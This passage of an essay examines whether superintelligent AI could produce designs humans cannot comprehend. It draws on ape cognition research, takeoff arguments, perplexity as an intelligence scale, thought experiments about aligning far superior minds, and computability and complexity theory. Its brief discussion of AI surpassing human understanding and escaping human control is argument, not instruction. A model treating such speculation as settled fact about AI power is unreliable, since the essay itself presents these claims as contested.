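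This is strong evidence that two groups with similar brains can differ enormously in what they design, but much weaker evidence that brains are unimportant. Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), without developing anything like human technology. A child born 40,000 years ago and brought up today could presumably become an engineer. Apes raised among humans and trained in symbols for years have not got beyond the language of a two- or three-year-old child. They could absorb only a little of the human culture around them.

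### Animals that learn what they could not invent

Researchers used to think that only humans could accumulate culture. One version of this idea, the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, is that apes never copy know-how. A chimpanzee that sees another cracking nuts may become interested in nuts and stones, but works out the technique alone. If so, a group's traditions could never get beyond what each member could invent.

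van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. They set up a box that gave out peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball in, and pushed it shut. In three months not one of the 66 managed it, although both groups broke the lid off once and helped themselves. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the following sessions 14 others learned the trick, each after watching somebody do it at least nine times. It was not easy to learn. A chimpanzee called Renate watched 406 times and never got a peanut.

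Bumblebees can do something similar. Bridges and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before a red tab would move and uncover sugar water. No bee worked this out on its own, even in a colony given closed boxes for three hours a day for 24 days. When untrained bees foraged alongside a trained one, 5 of the 15 learned to open the box. A bumblebee's brain is tiny compared with a chimpanzee's, so learning something one could not have invented doesn't in itself require great intelligence.

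These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that only humans can copy know-how. But humans devised the technique in both experiments, and neither tested whether the animals would improve it and pass on the improvement, which is how human technology developed.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that animals can also accumulate cultural changes and copy them accurately, as when humpback whale songs grow more complex and spread between groups. In their view, human culture is unusual because it is open-ended, meaning that it keeps spreading to new activities, while animal cultures affect only a few, such as feeding and courtship.

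Open-endedness describes well how humans differ from chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain what causes the difference. One possible cause is greater information capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees use around 20 kinds of tool, more than any other nonhuman species, but that animals seldom use one tool to make another. A person who can hold in mind a tool, the second tool it will make and the purpose of the second tool can choose from far more designs, and each new tool makes others possible.

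### Belief revision and imagination in apes

Recent experiments have also found signs that apes have individual abilities people once thought only humans had. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid pieces of apple in boxes and gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where the pieces were. According to ScienceAlert, seeing the apple go into a box was strong evidence, while hearing a rattle or seeing a few crumbs was weaker. The chimpanzees changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger than the old and otherwise kept to their first choice, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted.

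Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with humans using symbols, could keep track of something imaginary. In Scientific American's account, they pretended to fill two empty cups with juice from an empty jug, then pretended to pour one out. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup. When they repeated the test with an imaginary grape, he was right in 68.9% of trials, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*.

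This is relevant to design because inventors usually have to imagine a thing before making it. In Science News Explores' *A bonobo's imaginary tea party hints that apes can pretend*, the cognitive scientist O'Madagain gives the bicycle as an example. But Kanzi was following other people's pretense, and nobody showed that he could make up his own. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science that it would be "a big leap" to compare Kanzi with two-year-olds, who routinely drink from empty cups in play. Kanzi was also a single animal with a very unusual upbringing.

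Such abilities don't always show at the first attempt. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026) reports evidence that apes can reason about a hidden part of an object. But only 1 of 12 apes showed any sign of this in the first experiment, and performance improved modestly after small changes to the procedure. The apes may have needed some relevant experience before they could make the inference.

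These studies suggest that apes reason in some of the ways humans do, but over shorter and simpler problems. That fits a difference of degree better than a missing faculty, though it doesn't narrow the gap between what humans and apes can design.

### Where the ability to design comes from

If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, humans can design complicated things because each human brain can do a kind of reasoning that apes can't. Culture gives people more to reason about, but it could not have developed far without that ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi also trace the advantage to the individual brain, but they think the difference is one of degree. On their theory, a modest increase in capacity lets a mind learn rules it couldn't learn before, which make new kinds of design possible. If the explanation is language, the advantage comes partly from individuals and partly from groups, because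 words help each person think and also let people combine what they know.

Henrich attributes most of the human ability to design to accumulated knowledge and the community that maintains it. In his view, a person without that knowledge would be a poor designer, however capable their brain. The strongest form of this view, which gives innate brainpower no important part, does not easily explain why apes who grew up among humans still learned so little. Herrmann and colleagues' version avoids this problem because they think humans evolved special skills for absorbing culture.

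The evidence best supports the view that individual ability and learning from others are both necessary, and that each makes the other more valuable. Cantlon and Piantadosi present their theory as compatible with versions of the cultural one in which learning and memory also expanded. Having more to learn from others may also favor better brains over evolutionary time. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species, even though all the animals tested lived in zoos. A comparison of two species can't establish the cause, but the result is what one would expect if opportunities to learn from others had favored greater individual ability.

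Premise 2 is therefore more convincing about understanding than about invention. Humans have built helicopters, and the humans of 40,000 years ago had not, because of what people learned in between. Chimpanzees can't understand a helicopter even when people try to teach them, so they are limited by what they can learn rather than by a lack of accumulated knowledge.

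## Does the comparison with chimpanzees carry over to AI?

A chimpanzee will never learn how a helicopter flies, but showing that people might one day be equally unable to understand a machine's designs takes a further argument. Bostrom gave one in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared Kanzi, the bonobo from the imaginary-juice experiment, with the physicist Edward Witten. Witten's brain is larger and may be wired somewhat differently, but the two brains are otherwise much the same. Bostrom argued that the differences can't be very complicated, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only about 250,000 generations have passed since the two species' last common ancestor. Yet those minor changes took humans from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He concluded that further changes to the machinery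 of thinking could also have enormous consequences.

Yudkowsky added an argument about diminishing returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If each gain in intelligence were much harder to find than the one before, evolution should have slowed as it approached humans. But the step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as the step to Homo erectus from Australopithecus, an earlier ancestor with a smaller brain. So there is no sign that the returns were running out when humans appeared.

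If these arguments succeed, they show that AI could become able to do far more than people can. Concluding that people could not understand how AI does it requires a further argument.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the analogy has a sample size of one. Its author points out that chimpanzees don't reshape their surroundings, and that they share their habitat with lions and leopards, which are presumably less intelligent but quite often kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it. Humans may dominate because of some qualitative divide between them and all other animals, and the author considers it an open question whether there is a similar divide between people and AI.

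One commenter replied that all the other pairs of species are at the low end of the intelligence scale. If intelligence gives an advantage only above some threshold, comparing two species below it can't show what happens above it. This answers the leopard example, but it makes the analogy less useful for forecasting, because the only known threshold is the one humans have already crossed and, as the commenter admits, nobody knows where the next one is.

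The leopard example is also a weaker objection to a claim about comprehension than to one about power. Leopards presumably don't understand why a chimpanzee pushes a twig into a termite mound, but that gives the chimpanzee no power over them. Animals may often fail to understand each other's techniques, even though one species rarely dominates the rest.

### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano explained the jump from chimpanzees to humans differently in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He accepted that if evolution had been selecting chimpanzees mainly for making technology, the comparison would suggest that tripling an AI system's computing power and adding a little fine-tuning could transform what it can do. But chimpanzees' survival depended mostly on other skills, so natural selection may never have favored simple changes that would have made them much better at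 technology. Once such skills began to matter for survival, evolution could improve them very quickly. But AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should already have found the easy improvements, and Christiano expected their progress to be smoother.

His argument is about how suddenly AI will improve and sets no limit on how far. AI could still far surpass people through smooth progress. But smooth progress would matter for comprehension, because people could study the designs of each slightly better system before the next one arrived. Chimpanzees have no such series of intermediates to learn from, since every species between them and humans is extinct.

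Recent experience with language models is a partial reply to Christiano. Developers first train these models to predict text, and many of their other abilities emerge as by-products, much as technology did in human evolution. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes giving open mathematical problems to the company's models for more than a year. Groundbreaking results began when OpenAI switched to a model that predicted text somewhat better. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of prediction.

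A useful ability can arrive suddenly while what developers are optimizing improves gradually. Some of this suddenness probably comes from the test, because a model gets no credit for almost solving an open problem. Developers also train models directly on science and coding after the text-prediction stage. Christiano accepted that such jumps happen within the training of a single system, but denied that they happen to the field as a whole. The results in mathematics count against the second claim.

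### Starting with human culture

Bostrom attributes missiles directly to humans' better brains, but humans had those brains for most of their existence without anything like missiles. A commenter on the forum post quotes the writer David Chapman, who observes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. If humans' later power came mostly from accumulated culture, a machine with a better "brain" might also have to wait a long time for the benefits.

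Unlike early humans, however, language models start with much of what human culture took thousands of years to work out, because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Another commenter suspects that someone in 1950 with a modern model's code and computing power, but no internet to train it on, could not have done very much. This implies that a lot of current AI's ability comes from people. Training on human writing also makes AI's designs somewhat easier for people to understand, because the system learns human concepts.

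AI might then build up a culture of its own. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while software can copy itself in minutes. One participant in the discussion imagines waking up for only one day a month while everyone else carries on, and expects to feel overwhelmed after a few such days. But someone in that position has only fallen behind, and could catch up if the others stopped. Accumulating culture faster, like speed in general, could at most make designs incomprehensible in practice.

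The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the point from culture to tools in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Modern humans differ little from ancient ones biologically, but they can alter the planet's climate, so in a sense they are already superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability includes technology, which now includes AI, so the fair comparison would be between AI and people who use AI. They expected few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where human limits matter so much that machines far outperform people. Research mathematics may now be another such task.

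Tools also extend what people can achieve more than what they can understand. A chess player, for example, can copy an engine's moves without knowing why they are good. To help people understand a design, a tool would have to explain it in steps they could follow, and whether it could do so depends partly on their own abilities.

### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans cannot occur again. Humans have symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack, and improve on their ancestors' technology, which chimpanzees hardly do. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences. Humans went from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets very accurately. A smarter mind could make those predictions slightly more accurate, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some.

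Vinding quotes Robin Hanson's answer to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. Humans can understand abstract ideas, and they have sciences of mind, such as neuroscience and computer science, that apply to many possible minds besides their own. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. People can already calculate how much computing it could do before the star died and how long its messages would take to reach other stars.

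Such calculations establish limits on what a machine can do without explaining how it works. A passenger can calculate how much fuel an airliner burns without knowing what keeps it in the air. Hanson, too, claims only that people can grasp the general nature of a superior mind, not that they can understand everything it makes.

A zero-to-one step is also much easier to recognize afterwards. Before language existed, no animal could have identified it as the thing it lacked. If humans are missing something equally important, they might describe everything beyond them as refinement because they can't picture any other kind of progress. This possibility isn't evidence that anything is missing, but it means Vinding can't establish that no such steps remain by listing the ones humans have taken.

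His argument does weaken premise 5, that understanding depends on the size of the gap in intelligence, because language may have taken humans past a threshold that chimpanzees never reached.

### Is there one scale?

The writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, as the phrase "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" assumes. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a horse, which nobody has a scientific way to do. Squirrels can remember for years where they buried thousands of acorns, which no human could, but they are poor at most other things. Kelly expects AI to be similarly uneven. He notes that machines as a class can outdo people at every physical task, but no single machine beats an average person at everything, because engineers always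 have to trade one strength against another.

Trade-offs limit a designer only when resources are fixed. An adult outperforms a small child at almost every mental task, and a machine with far more computing power than a brain might outperform an adult in the same way. Specialized machines working together might also produce a design that people find incomprehensible, even if no single machine were better than people at everything.

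Kelly also asks why intelligence could not have a limit at or just above the human level, since everything else in physics seems to be finite. Conitzer finds it implausible that humans are already near a local maximum, given how recently they appeared. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to build computers were also about as intelligent as anything could be.

Vinding criticizes a version of the intelligence scale that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100. The differences between people are tiny on this scale, but in chess a beginner has a rating of around 300 and Carlsen's highest was 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. Computers needed more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

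The figure for perfect play is doubtful. TechSpot's rating of 3653 for Stockfish already exceeds it, so either the estimate was too low or engine and human ratings aren't comparable. Chess also has a ceiling, perfect play, whereas an open-ended activity such as engineering may leave much more room above the best human. But Vinding is right that the spacing on the scale came from intuition, and it is badly wrong in chess, where people can check it.

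Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that AI might also be hard to understand because it is "strange", meaning that it works by methods unlike those of "familiar" human intelligence. The stranger a mind is, the easier it may be for people to miss what it is doing. They discuss image-recognition programs that mistake one object for another after somebody alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Critics took these errors as proof that the programs understood nothing, but later experiments showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see.

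A mind can be hard to understand without being more intelligent than ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also mention octopuses, whose goals people find hard to understand although nobody thinks octopuses are smarter than people. If AI's designs baffle people, this may be because AI thinks differently, and better translation methods might then help more than greater intelligence would.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

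In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a single scale for AI that is much more precise than the one from rats to Einstein. A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

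Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. He suggests that a measure based on perplexity could become "a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI described perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Altman warned that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" might also be beyond human control.

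Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

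| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is well behind it in capability, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this problem, in which two reasonable measures rank the same systems differently.

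Over longer periods, the measure can fail to reflect most of the improvement in models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models improved greatly. Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it would score poorly.

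Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. He expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible loss. Equal distances on the scale would then represent unequal differences in ability, which affects what "by as much" means. He also says he doesn't know what new abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.7.

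OpenAI's published perplexity numbers measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code. A chimpanzee can't take that test, and a programmer who guessed tokens badly might still understand the code perfectly. Perplexity is useful for comparing language models before later training, but it can't measure how far humans are above chimpanzees, so it can't show when AI would be equally far above humans.

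### Ants who try to align humans

Conitzer assumes, without measuring anything, that superintelligent AI is to people roughly as people are to ants, and asks what successfully aligning it would look like. He explores the question through imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with their own interests, each under a different set of rules.

In one story, the humans may give the ants information but may not intervene. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but fail to explain a fungal disease. In another, the humans may do only things that ants would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, so many colonies collapse. Later the humans may do anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is. In the last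 memoir, a council has long since given up asking the ants what they want, and tries to work out what they would want if they understood what humans understand.

Conitzer acknowledges where the analogy fails. Ants could never have brought about the situation in his stories, and people make AI, whereas humans and ants both evolved. He doesn't argue that AI will get that far ahead of people, and he discusses several less extreme possibilities, such as AI that is vastly better than people only in some respects. The stories therefore show what such a large gap would mean for people who wanted to give AI instructions, but they aren't evidence that the gap will exist.

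Conitzer's stories make it clearer than Urban's skyscraper does that good intentions don't help when the ants can't form the concepts. His humans are on the ants' side, and in some of the stories they try hard to explain themselves. But Conitzer built the ants' inability into the stories. To suggest that people have similar limits, he points to quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive explanation a century after it was first developed. This is weak evidence, because physicists can predict what a quantum device will do and how changing a part would affect it, which is enough for understanding by the standard that engineers apply to bridges.

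### Which premise the comparison supports

The comparison most strongly supports the modest claim in premise 3, that AI *may* come to exceed humans greatly. A fairly small physical change led to an enormous difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans, and nothing suggests that this could not happen again beyond the human brain. The comparison does not support the words "by as much", because we have no scale for comparing the two gaps.

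The comparison with chimpanzees gives less support to premise 4, that a wide cognitive gap brings a wide design gap. Humans design far better things than chimpanzees, but humans had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they designed most of those things.

The comparison provides almost no support for premise 5. Chimpanzees are much less intelligent than humans overall, and they also lack abstract language. Either fact could explain why they don't understand helicopters, and a comparison of one pair of species can't establish which does. Separating the two explanations would require minds that all use language but differ enormously in ability. The nearest available comparison is between people. A chess beginner is rated about 2,500 points below Carlsen and can still follow many of his explanations, which favors the view that language matters more than the size of the gap in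 ability. But Carlsen and the beginner have the same kind of brain, and a superintelligence might have a very different kind of mind from ours.

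## Are there things no human could understand?

A superintelligence with a very different kind of mind from ours might think about things that no human brain can represent. Some people deny that any such things exist, and their best argument comes from the theory of computation.

### What a person can compute with a pencil

The mathematician Alan Turing founded much of that theory by analyzing how people calculate. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he compared a person calculating a number to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, on the grounds that human memory is limited. The machine, now called a Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules.

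Turing wanted to make precise the idea of an "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: it has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps, a person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it demands no insight or ingenuity.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The converse is also true, because a Turing machine's program is a list of exact instructions that a person with enough paper and time could follow. Today's AI systems run on digital computers, which can compute only what a Turing machine can. A person could therefore, in principle, do by hand every calculation these systems do.

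The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Turing did not prove that his machines could do whatever any machine could do. Whether some physical process could compute more is an open empirical question. If one could, a future machine might use it to get results that nobody could work out by hand, but there is no sign that AI needs such a process.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch replies in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if human brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. Deutsch believes that humans can explain anything that can be explained, which would make them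 "universal explainers". According to *Conversations with Tyler*, he thinks the universe is comprehensible but can never be understood fully.

If Deutsch is right, premise 5 of the inference from chimpanzees is false. On his view, chimpanzees can't understand helicopters because they are not universal explainers, and making a machine more intelligent could not put people in the same position. Some designs might still take people too long to follow, but none would be incomprehensible in principle.

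### Carrying out a computation without understanding it

An effective method requires no insight, so a person's ability to carry out every such method doesn't show that they can understand anything. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A clerk who did one of these every second, without sleeping, would finish after about 6,300 years and would know which token the model produces without knowing why.

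Understanding a program takes more than carrying out its steps. A ten-year-old who can do long multiplication could, given enough time, carry out the steps of every program ever written without understanding them all.

People can also understand a result without computing it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, a short rule that produces enormous numbers. A person with an infinite notebook and infinite time could probably compute A(5,5), but doing so would have little to do with understanding the answer. The universe has no room to write the number out, yet a mathematician can show in a few lines that it is a power of two minus three and that its last digit is 3.

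Deutsch could reply that understanding is a kind of computation, so a brain that can run any program can run one that understands. But a brain has limited memory, so most of a long program would have to run on paper. The person working through the pages might then understand no more than the clerk does.

Paper stores information well, but a person can look at only a little of it at a time. To notice a pattern such as ABAB, people have to hold its parts in mind together. They partly get around this limit by using words, such as "aunt", that combine several ideas. External memory can therefore make up for a small working memory if somebody can divide the subject into small enough pieces. Deutsch's argument doesn't show that every subject can be divided like this.

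Differences between people raise another difficulty. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether all humans can explain everything that the smartest humans can. The interviewer said that 21 to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, and that people at this level can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. A defender of Deutsch could blame poor schooling or lack of interest, and the survey doesn't show what these adults could learn with years of good teaching.

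But suppose some healthy adults could never learn quantum computing, no matter how long they studied. Then either the threshold for universal understanding lies within the normal human range, or the ability to understand comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, there is no obvious reason why the most capable humans should have as much of it as any mind could.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the questions people can't yet answer into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this idea into a theory in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey, for example, presumably can't grasp the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real,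 and McGinn sees no reason to assume that human minds can grasp everything that is real.

He supports this with a comparison to the senses. Every species perceives some properties of the world and misses others, and minds are biological products too. He also imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain the many things that people explain in terms of atoms. It might still notice that something needed explaining, and it would then be permanently puzzled.

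McGinn argues that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces conscious experience, but that people will never grasp what that property is. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. He also uses the example of bats, which find their way by echolocation. A full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would have to include a concept of those experiences. People can't form that concept because they have never had the experiences, so they couldn't grasp the theory.

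McGinn's argument works only if a theory must convey what an experience is like. That is doubtful, since someone blind from birth can learn how the eye and brain process color. The argument also relies on a special feature of consciousness. An engine or a proof can be explained without mentioning what anything feels like, so even if McGinn is right about consciousness, he gives little reason to expect most designs to be beyond human comprehension.

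### Why nobody can point to an agreed mystery

There is no agreed example of a question permanently beyond human minds. McGinn admits that a long record of failure suggests a question is beyond us but scarcely proves it. The philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever out of reach, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that cognitive closure is an intuition rather than an argument, as McGinn acknowledges, and that it fits badly with intellectual history.

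However, the lack of an agreed example is only weak evidence against closure. When people can ask a question but not answer it, they can't easily tell whether they will ever be able to. There might also be questions they lack the concepts to ask, as monkeys lack the concepts to ask about electrons. A list of everything people find puzzling could therefore leave out the things they are least able to understand.

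Machine-made designs could provide better evidence. A monkey that sees somebody switch on a lamp can learn that the switch works, even though it can't wonder about electrons. Similarly, people could see that a machine's design worked, and so at least know there was something to explain, even if they lacked the concepts to ask the right questions about it.

Such a design might also show whether people can have a true theory without grasping it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". In one sense, people understand part of the world if they have an accurate and connected account of it. In the other, they understand a theory if it makes sense to them, whether or not it is true. Someone can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly, in which the sun goes around the earth, and still be wrong about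 the solar system. People might also produce a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to anybody.

If people could use such a theory to work out what would happen when part of a machine changed, they would understand a good deal about the machine by the standard engineers apply to bridges. If the theory were so complicated that only a computer could get predictions out of it, they would know what would happen but not why, much like the clerk.

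### Designs too long to study

Even if humans could in principle understand anything, they have limited time. Suppose an engineer studies 20 pages of dense technical material a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years, which is a generous assumption. The engineer would get through 200,000 pages in a career. If the shortest full description of a design ran to a million pages, studying it would take five careers, even if the engineer could understand every page.

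Fifty engineers could read the million-page description in four years if each read 20,000 pages. That might be enough if each could understand their own share separately. But if any page might affect any other, somebody would also have to check how the pages fit together. A million pages make about 500 billion pairs. At one minute a pair, one person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about four million years to check them all.

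The length of an object's shortest full description can be defined mathematically as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The first million digits of pi also have a very low complexity, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other.

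Most strings of binary digits can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself, because there aren't enough short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

A summary can include everything in a design only if the design has patterns that allow a shorter description. If a million-page design consisted of one 500-page module repeated 2,000 times, an engineer could learn the module and then how the copies fit together. Without such patterns, a 500-page summary would have to leave out nearly everything. That might not matter, since engineers can safely ignore most of the detail in a bridge, but the summary would fail if the omitted details affected whether the design worked.

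Kolmogorov complexity is an imperfect measure of how hard something is to understand, because it counts irrelevant details and ignores how long a program takes to run. For example, perfect chess can be described very briefly, as the rules plus an instruction to examine every possible continuation, but nobody can learn to play perfectly from that description.

A string's complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description, cannot be calculated in general. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, from any fixed and consistent set of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity is above a certain limit. Engineers who had failed for decades to shorten a design's very long description could suspect that no short one existed, but might be unable to prove it.

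### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Greater ability need not make a system harder to describe, since a simple program can become better at chess just by searching for longer. But there is a limit to how simple a very general predictor can be. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg's proof goes as follows:

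1. Take any predictor, and build a sequence by asking it for its next prediction and then writing down the opposite digit.
2. The predictor is wrong about every digit of this sequence.
3. A program for the sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
4. Suppose that the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity greater than *n*.

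Conclusion: the predictor's own complexity must be at least about *n*.

Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above *n* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The theorem is about predictors that learn all such sequences, so a simple predictor can still learn some very complex ones. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually succeed on a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros.

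Legg also proves that every consistent formal system has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, nobody can prove within the system that a predictor learns every sequence up to that level. For reasonable choices, he puts the limit at around 1,000 binary digits, about as much as a line or two of text. The limit would apply to a superintelligence as well as people if both used the same axioms. It doesn't prevent anyone from understanding how a particular predictor works.

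The theorem gives some support to the idea that very general intelligence can't have a short, elegant explanation. But it doesn't show that useful AI must be too complex to understand. A predictor with a complexity of 10,000 binary digits would fit on a page. The sequences that require a complex predictor also take a very long time to compute. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence whose first *n* digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, once *n* is large enough. That predictor is far too slow to be practical, because it tries an enormous number of programs. A practical system may need a long program to run fast, but Legg's theorem doesn't show how long the program must be.

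### Ideas that people would be unlikely to have

A machine might also be hard to understand because it uses unfamiliar concepts. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could be alien to scientists. A "cultural alien" comes up with ideas that scientists can understand but find unfamiliar, because none of them has the right combination of experience and reading. A "cognitive alien" makes predictions that no human scientist could understand or represent.

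Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system of the cultural kind in *The Alien Space of Science*. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and grouped these into 273 recurring ideas. They then trained one small model to estimate whether a set of ideas could plausibly belong in the same paper, and another to estimate whether any group of existing researchers was likely to combine them. The system scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three ideas and picked out 300 that were plausible but unlikely to occur to existing researchers. A language model turned each set into a research proposal.

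To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025. They checked how many of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers were among its top 10,000 out of more than 1.1 million possibilities. When the system ranked combinations by plausibility alone, it found 762, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. When it also gave some weight to how unlikely researchers were to think of a combination, it found fewer overall, but 40 of them were entirely new, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

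Ten raters with postgraduate degrees compared some of the system's proposals with others. The system's proposals averaged 4.03 for overall quality, as did proposals whose ideas the language model Claude Opus 4.7 had chosen. Proposals based on random combinations averaged 3.75, and there were only 40 reviews, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much the method improves quality.

These proposals are at most unforeseen, not incomprehensible. They were written in ordinary scientific language, so the raters could judge them. Artiles and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature. Their work shows that a machine can search where people tend not to look without being more intelligent than people or hard for them to understand.

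### Distinctions with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these "xeno-representations" and contrast them with the ideas that Artiles and colleagues studied, which people can understand once someone states them.

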